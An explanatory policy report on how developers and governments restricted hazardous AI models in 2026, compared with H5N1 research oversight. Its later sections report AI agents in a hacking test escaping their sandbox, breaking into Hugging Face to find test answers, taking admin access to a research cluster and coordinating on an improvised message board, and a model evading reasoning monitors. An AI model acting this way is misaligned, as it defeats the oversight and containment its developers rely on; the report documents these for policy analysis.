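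## How do AI developers decide who may use a hazardous model?

Under P3CO, a laboratory proposed an experiment, NIH paid for it and a panel at HHS reviewed it. A company that trains a hazardous AI model proposes, funds and reviews the work itself. The leading developers have written safety frameworks, which set out in advance what the company will do if a model passes certain tests. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted a model that was unusually good at hacking. All three eventually offered the public a version with safeguards and kept the strongest hacking functions for vetted users.

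### From a test result to a release decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how a developer gets from a test to a decision. It starts from capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which the company requires stronger protection. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities the model would need for that. It calls the result a critical capability level. A new model then goes through these steps:

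1. Before the first release outside the company, staff test how close the model comes to each critical level. They give it tools and extra computing power, because attackers would do the same.
2. If the results pass an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level, staff and sometimes outside experts examine the risk more closely.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, Google adds safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and checks on users, and tries to break them. It also protects the model's weights against theft.
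4. Staff write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. An internal body, the "appropriate governance function", accepts or rejects the argument before release.

Under their 2025 rules, OpenAI and Anthropic also made the final decision internally. At OpenAI, a group of staff advised the leadership, which decided under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the decision.

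Google counts a small, private release as less risky than a public one and may let a few trusted testers use a model before the full assessment. A developer can therefore make a risk acceptable by limiting access, even if its other safeguards are unfinished.

Google also considers what people can already get elsewhere. If another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, Google assumes that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. Google says that some of its protections are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them.

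### What counts as too capable

OpenAI rates hazardous hacking ability as High or Critical, and had rated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

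A model reaches Google's critical level for hacking if it can help with high-impact attacks that would add expected harm on a "severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Testers can check OpenAI's conditions fairly directly by giving the model a protected system to attack. To apply Google's, they also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. But Google's definition could cover a model that makes thousands of mediocre criminals more effective, even if it never defeats a strong defence on its own. OpenAI covers that kind of danger with its lower level, High.

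The companies' thresholds are more alike for biology. Google has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would be significant but not severe. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the High level if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat, and the Critical level included helping experts create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's 2025 threshold also concerned people with basic technical training. All three companies worried mainly about amateurs and small groups, who have the most to gain from a model's help.

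Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking, which it listed as a subject for further study. A year later, hacking was the main reason the company restricted its best model. Thresholds written in advance are useful only for dangers the developer has thought of, so a developer also needs a way to hold back a model that its rules don't cover.

Google recommends the same security for the weights of models with hazardous capabilities in biology or hacking, strong enough to resist disloyal employees and well-funded criminals. Its reasons for not recommending stronger security differ between the two. Defences against biological weapons are hard to build, but the amateurs whom a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Foreign governments might well try to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects defenders to limit the damage by automating their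 own work.

### When the tests are inconclusive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, whose knowledge of such weapons was much greater. The company called the decision precautionary and provisional. It tightened the security of the model's weights and added filters against a narrow range of weapons-related requests, but the public could use the model from the first day.

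Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself. Unless it could show that the model was below the threshold, it would treat the model as above it. The 2014 funding pause also shifted the burden of proof, but it stopped experiments while the debate continued. With Opus 4, Anthropic only had to add filters and security if it was in doubt, which made the burden much easier for the company to accept.

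OpenAI faced a more disruptive version of the same problem in August 2026. After testing a forthcoming model, Astra, for a few days, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it ran more tests and strengthened the safeguards. Just over three weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

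Google allows for uncertainty by leaving a margin between the alert threshold and the critical level. If a model sets off the alert but staff conclude that it is still far from the critical level, they may adjust the alert threshold. That makes sense when the test was too easy, but repeated adjustments could eliminate the margin.

Developers require less proof that their safeguards work than that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A company may treat its model as dangerous because it cannot prove otherwise, then release it because it finds its own safeguards convincing. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but its announcement gave no figure for how much risk would have been too much. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective judgement.

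### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations, many of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, people could use such a model to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons if it were generally released. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

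Anthropic then split its best models into two products so that it could offer one to the public. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. After a US government order interrupted access to the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic initially restored access only to a set of American organisations.

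Anthropic also now lets organisations apply for vetted access, which it previously offered to partners it chose. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Security teams can also apply for advanced hacking functions on less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing an alternative in which automated checks run on data stored in the customer's own systems.

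Anthropic's published scores give some idea of how much Fable's users lose to its safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3, so the safeguards rarely interfered. For hacking and protein design, Anthropic published only the Mythos scores, so the loss is unclear in the two fields where it should be largest. On protein design, Mythos scored 85.1 percent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off scored 82.6. In that field at least, the gap between the models is small, and what users can do depends heavily on the safeguards.

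### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI based Astra's rating on several kinds of evidence. The model scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate trials run by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

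The Critical rating required protection against both malicious users and the model itself. In an earlier incident, AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters and monitoring, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. In tests that tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch the rest.

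OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model widely two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, but OpenAI planned to widen this access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The rating determined which safeguards OpenAI had to add before the public release and which functions it would hold back.

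One of those safeguards, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it was less likely to violate safety restrictions. That is relevant evidence, but the decision relies more on the model's good behaviour at a time when that behaviour is becoming harder to check.

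### Google's two-week restriction

Google already had a group of vetted users when it announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. It had launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, as Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The partners initially received a smaller model specialised in security. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools.

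Google first released its Argon model only to vetted security experts, to prevent misuse by hackers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Zorz (2026) adds in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that trusted defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without safeguards against hacking. Google was still using early testers' feedback to adjust the safeguards for everyone else, and was giving the US government access under a voluntary process.

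On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* a wider release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google also expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). The public had waited about two weeks, compared with a few months for a model of Anthropic's Mythos class.

### Which biological capabilities need control

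These thresholds mostly fit models that can answer questions and carry out tasks. They are harder to apply to models of proteins and genomes, which testers cannot question in ordinary language. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *PLOS Computational Biology*, proposes a way to choose which abilities of such models need control. The proposal draws heavily on the history of the gain-of-function debate, in which co-author Thomas Inglesby had taken part.

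They want testers to look for dangerous capabilities, whichever pathogen is involved. A list of pathogens is easy to follow and still useful for deciding who may possess an organism, but it leaves out anything new and can make people less watchful for dangers not on it. An AI model might help someone combine parts of several organisms into something no list contains. Testers should therefore ask whether a model could help give any pathogen a dangerous property, such as the ability to spread more easily. NSABB's 2016 definition likewise did not use a list of viruses.

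Because nobody can test for every possible harm, Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic in people or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. A toxin, or a germ that does not spread, can kill many people, but its damage is more limited than a pandemic's. They took their categories from the 2024 US policy on pathogen research and gave examples of matching AI capabilities. When they wrote, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the examples, so most of the list concerns possible future dangers.

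They also want developers to settle thresholds and responses before the tests. A developer would announce before training what it would do if the model turned out to be too capable, such as removing data, restricting access or submitting the model to a government review of risks and benefits. This would make it harder to move the threshold after an inconvenient result.

The main obstacle is measuring a model's hazardous abilities. Somebody usually has to make a newly designed virus or protein to find out whether it works, and testing a dangerous design could cause an accident. Pannu and colleagues therefore favour harmless substitute tests that measure the same ability, but no such test has an agreed pass mark. The developers of Evo 2 adapted an existing test, but it measures skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

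Academic developers usually publish their code and weights, so a threshold for their models will have little effect unless it applies before publication.

### The seller as judge

The most obvious objection to all these arrangements is that the developer both profits from a release and decides whether it is safe. NIH had a similar conflict of interest under P3CO, but the review panel sat outside NIH, whereas a developer's reviewers usually work for the company. Trusted access can also become a sales advantage. Flynn describes Fairwind's members as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, so buying from Google is one way to qualify.

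The developers reply that outsiders do take part. Google used both external and internal testers for Argon's safeguards, and OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common way to rate how serious safeguard failures are. In August and September, OpenAI also gave its own model the worst rating and delayed it at some disadvantage to itself, which counts against the crudest form of the objection.

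But OpenAI also decided when to end the delay. Outsiders find such decisions hard to check, partly because some companies keep their biological tests secret for fear of helping attackers. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers could share these tests with each other and with governments. Each developer would still make its own decision, but governments and other developers would have more information with which to criticize it.

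### Small organisations and foreign ones

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are large, well known or already customers. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google did not publish its selection criteria when it restricted an earlier security model in July 2026. By September, Google had said it would prioritise governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the technology platforms that many others depend on. Members must limit use to their own security, incident response or penetration testing teams. This is sensible, but a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may have no such team.

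Google replies that securing a widely used platform protects millions of people who never use the model. It also helps in other ways. Any Google Cloud customer can use its repair tool with publicly available models, and Zorz reports that the security company Wiz used Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fix dangerous weaknesses for free. Such a service may suit a small hospital better than access to Argon, since the hospital would not need experts to run the model or interpret the results. It also limits how many people have access to the model. But the hospital depends on someone else to decide when to scan it.

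OpenAI argues for admitting more users. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that when the company presented GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised security model, in April 2026, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said its approach would let in organisations such as local water utilities. OpenAI was also working with US state governments and starting to brief Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI calls for "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted actors across society.

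More users mean more chances of a stolen password or a dishonest employee, so wide access needs better monitoring. Giving close allies access first makes vetting easier, but hospitals and utilities in other countries then have to wait, even though they may run the same software.

### Defenders blocked by the safeguards

A request to find a flaw in a system can look the same whether it comes from the system's owner or an attacker. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. They might slow or stop legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks unrelated to security. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Fried (2026) reports that the company accepted that its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin replied that, without appropriate safeguards,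 the same capabilities could make attackers more effective.

That justifies safeguards, but not any particular level of strictness. A defender who cannot use the best model may leave a flaw unfixed that an attacker with a different model could exploit. Developers therefore make the public version cautious and give vetted defenders fewer restrictions. This works only if the people who need access can get verified quickly. In its announcements, OpenAI reported how many harmful hacking requests Astra refused, but not how much legitimate security work it blocked or how long applicants for fuller access would have to wait.

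## What legal powers have governments used to hold back a paper or a model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly chose their own restrictions in 2026. A government that disagrees with a developer's choice needs a legal power to overrule it, and few existing laws deal with knowledge or software that is dangerous because it works. Two governments have used export control, which requires a licence to send weapons and sensitive technology abroad. The Netherlands applied it to Fouchier's H5N1 paper in 2012, and the United States applied it to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Both restrictions ended before any court had settled whether the law applied.

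### A licence to publish

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper outright but had no law that let them, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. They turned to EU Regulation 428/2009, which controls trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulation covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing or producing them. Technology can mean written information, so the government treated sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the paper could help someone produce the virus as a weapon.

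The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Fouchier thought both exemptions covered the paper and at first vowed to submit it without a licence, risking up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. But he applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that Henk Bleker, the responsible minister, had considered freedom of research, health and safety, as well as the fact that NSABB and the US government now supported publication.

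Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that nobody should have needed a licence. Charatsis summarises the arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Fouchier maintained that the project sought the general principles of airborne transmission, using methods already in the scientific literature. The ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical aims and that known methods had produced new results. It added that leading journals would have been unlikely to accept the work if the results had not been new.

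In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", that exemptions should be read strictly, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. The judges accepted that licensing could delay scientific papers but considered preventing the spread of weapons more important.

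The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in July 2015 without deciding whether the government could require a licence. Fouchier had received a licence without conditions, so winning could not have improved his position, and the lower court should never have heard the case. The Dutch government still saw the outcome as a vindication. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity policy researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed they still needed a licence, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying. A scientist who followed that advice might have to leave the paper unpublished for years.

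The basic research exemption also conflicted with the best argument for publishing Fouchier's work, which was that the findings might help with surveillance and vaccines. The more useful the findings were, the harder it became to call the work basic. Van der Bruggen noticed that Fouchier had described the research as both basic and useful.

Export licensing suits a shipment much better than a paper. Normally an official asks who will receive the goods and what they will do with them, but anyone in any country can read a published article. Charatsis suggests that the requirement really served to delay publication worldwide while officials weighed the risks. It did give them time, though Fouchier had already described some of the results at a conference in Malta. Applying the same rule consistently would take a lot of work, since European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone published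 about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. Fouchier also pointed out that the list omitted H7N9, a new bird flu that had killed 43 people in China in 2013.

### A licence to use a model

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

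The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

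Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later said that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

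Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would practically stop if the government treated every developer this way. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other publicly available models already posed. If Stamos was right, switching off Fable did little to limit what attackers could do, though the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

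American export rules exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exemption fits Fable imperfectly because anyone could use the model, but Anthropic had never distributed the software itself. It fits open-weight models better because their developers publish the software. If courts applied the exemption to open-weight models, these export rules would be least useful against models that nobody can withdraw after release.

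There was also a more basic dispute over whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

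Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to acquiring it, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. This argument is serious, and Anthropic has complained about foreign companies doing this. But the Harvard essay compares giving access to a model with sharing an ordinary compiled program, which skilled people can sometimes turn back into something like source code. Despite that possibility, the rules do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

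An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, and wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was to return gradually, and Mythos was cleared only for American organisations, which may be why S&P Global called the reversal partial. Because the controls have been lifted, the court may have little left to decide, as was the case in Amsterdam.

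Fouchier at least knew which item on a public list was at issue, and could apply for a decision. Anthropic had to negotiate over a concern the letter did not specify, while its customers lost access to a service they had started to use. Neither case fitted a body of law built around borders and nationality. The terms of the June letter, for example, would have cut off a British hospital's access to Fable but not an American criminal's.

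### An order that ruled out licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a gentler approach. The White House had planned to sign a similar draft in May but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, which the final order cut to 30.

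The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials use a classified set of tests to measure a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
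3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. The tests cover hacking but not biology. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

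The president probably could not have required licensing by order alone. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that a mandatory system would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Another article there calls it regrettable that the review is not binding, but says the government's tests could become a good foundation for a binding one. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect people, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use a voluntary arrangement to gain control over much more than security.

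### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before the new process existed. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with roughly 20 administration-approved customers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, presumably the Critical level, so its rules alone would not have led to such a narrow release. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but did not want government approval of customers to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

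It is hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). July testimony by Kessler, the head of BIS, is more revealing and suggests that companies can hardly treat the path in the executive order as optional. Asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path.

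Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House had finished it by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described its contents, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

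The framework excludes open models and is explicitly not intended to restrict them after release. This spares researchers and small companies a burden, but it leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse.

Companies not invited to the briefings did not know what was in the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview, so they could not check the text to see whether the exclusion protected them.

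On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A week later Democrats were still pressing the White House for the August framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). As of 13 October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it let developers share them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

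The White House had apparently not published the framework by early December. Google's decision to give the government access to Gemini 4 Argon suggests that developers were cooperating anyway. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale expected more congressional investigations and advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

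### Duties that apply to every large developer

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written general rules instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires developers to wait for permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act is stricter. It imposes binding duties, and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its penalties as significant. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks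 and report serious incidents. The Act also provides a published legal route to what Commerce improvised in June, because the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Why funding gives so little control over AI

Governments face fewer legal obstacles to restricting research they fund. Nobody is entitled to a grant, so NIH could refuse one or attach conditions without showing that an experiment broke any law. But neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO review applied to scientists without federal funding.

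Nearly everyone who develops frontier AI is in that position. Private investors and paying customers finance the leading models, and in June both OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring stock market listings. If the US government withdrew every AI research grant, university laboratories would suffer, but the most capable models would keep improving.

Buying AI gives the government a little more influence. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may be at a disadvantage for federal contracts. That could matter to a company that sells a lot to the government, but it is a weak way to stop a release. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic still went on to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

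Trump has also suggested that the government could own part of the leading AI companies. As a shareholder, it might have some say over releases, but it would also profit from them, which would be a greater conflict of interest than NIH had.

Export control applies no matter who paid for a model, which explains much of its appeal. Its weakness is that it restricts only foreign access. Americans lost access to Fable after the June letter only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time. A developer with reliable identity checks could have kept serving American customers, including any who meant harm, so better identity checks would make export control less effective as an emergency stop.

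### Speed and company-by-company decisions

A government can act quickly by sending a letter to a single company. The June directive took effect within hours, whereas the P3CO policy took years. Kessler told the House committee that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which sign off on licence applications, did not need to sign off on such a letter from BIS. Speed matters because a hosted model can reach millions of people in days, so a government that must first write a general rule will usually act too late.

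Some critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Critics objected to how officials made the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, said the administration was choosing "company by company" who could use new models, with no law or oversight. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for acting after release, with no formal tests and no agreed threshold. Other developers therefore learned that they could lose a product overnight, but not how to avoid it.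 Some Republicans also had doubts about the agency, and Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine its policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

Anthropic's history with the administration made the missing explanation more damaging. The Pentagon had already declared the company a national security risk, and the two were in court. Officials may have acted purely on the technical evidence, but outsiders could not rule out retaliation. The same secrecy would let an administration favour a friendly company, or choose political allies as trusted partners, without anyone finding out.

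I think the need for speed justifies acting before consulting anyone, but not withholding the reasons for weeks afterwards. It also doesn't explain why the August framework was still unpublished in October, when there was no emergency. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But the government could disclose who makes the decision, how a developer can challenge it and how officials choose trusted partners. GAO asked for much the same openness about P3CO review.

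A better emergency power would expire after a few weeks unless officials gave the developer written reasons that a court could review. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president, and regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules. The Dutch case suggests that courts should also be able to rule on a restriction after it has ended. Otherwise, a government can grant the licence or withdraw the letter each time without a court ever deciding whether it had the power to impose the restriction.

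## Should the check come before creation, testing or release?

The Dutch government intervened when Fouchier was about to publish, and the US Commerce Department when Anthropic's models were already on sale. But in July 2026 an OpenAI model that the company never meant to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and no check on publication or release would have applied to it. Someone can check a hazardous capability at four points:

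1. Before creation, a funder or developer decides whether to run the experiment or train the model. Nothing exists yet that could escape, but the decision depends on a forecast.
2. During testing, people can measure what they have made, provided they can contain it.
3. During internal use, a developer's staff put the model to work, for instance on building its successor.
4. At release or publication, the evidence is at its best, but the hazard has already existed for some time.

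### Why publication was too late for H5N1

When NSABB received the H5N1 manuscripts in 2011, both laboratories had already made their viruses, and Fouchier had described some results at a conference. The board could influence only who would read the details, and even that failed because nobody could arrange restricted sharing in time. It had no say in whether the experiments were worth doing or whether the laboratories were safe enough. Paul Keim, the acting chair, worried most about the next experiment. The laboratory accidents of 2014 were another reason to act sooner, because a virus can leak whether or not anyone publishes a paper on it.

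Funding was the obvious place for an earlier check. An agency considering a grant can review a written plan before anyone has made the virus, and it can refuse or set conditions without a new law. The 2014 pause, P3CO review and the July 2026 policy therefore all worked through federal money. But officials have to judge the research before anyone has seen its results. The 2026 policy partly allows for this by requiring scientists to stop and report if their work unexpectedly becomes dangerous.

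### Most AI checks still come at release

Google's framework requires an assessment before a model's first release outside the company, and the White House's voluntary process gives officials access before release. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate the most powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, though the announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

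Many proposals for stricter rules place the check before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory review before public release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework centered on a mandatory government evaluation before release. Under this framework, the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline.

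A check before release makes sense for misuse, because release greatly increases the number of people who might misuse a model. But that check comes too late for accidents during testing, and for any theft of the model or use by its developer before then.

Some checks come earlier. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developers' policies also cover testing during training and when to halt development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. California's law also requires large developers to summarise for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

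### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on a difficult set of hacking tasks, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

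OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the incident. Training may have reinforced a habit of cheating in the internal research model mainly responsible. Many of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the AI agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on this test. The company believes the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

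People had also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this earlier activity was, and the hacking tests resumed after repairs.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company found a fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

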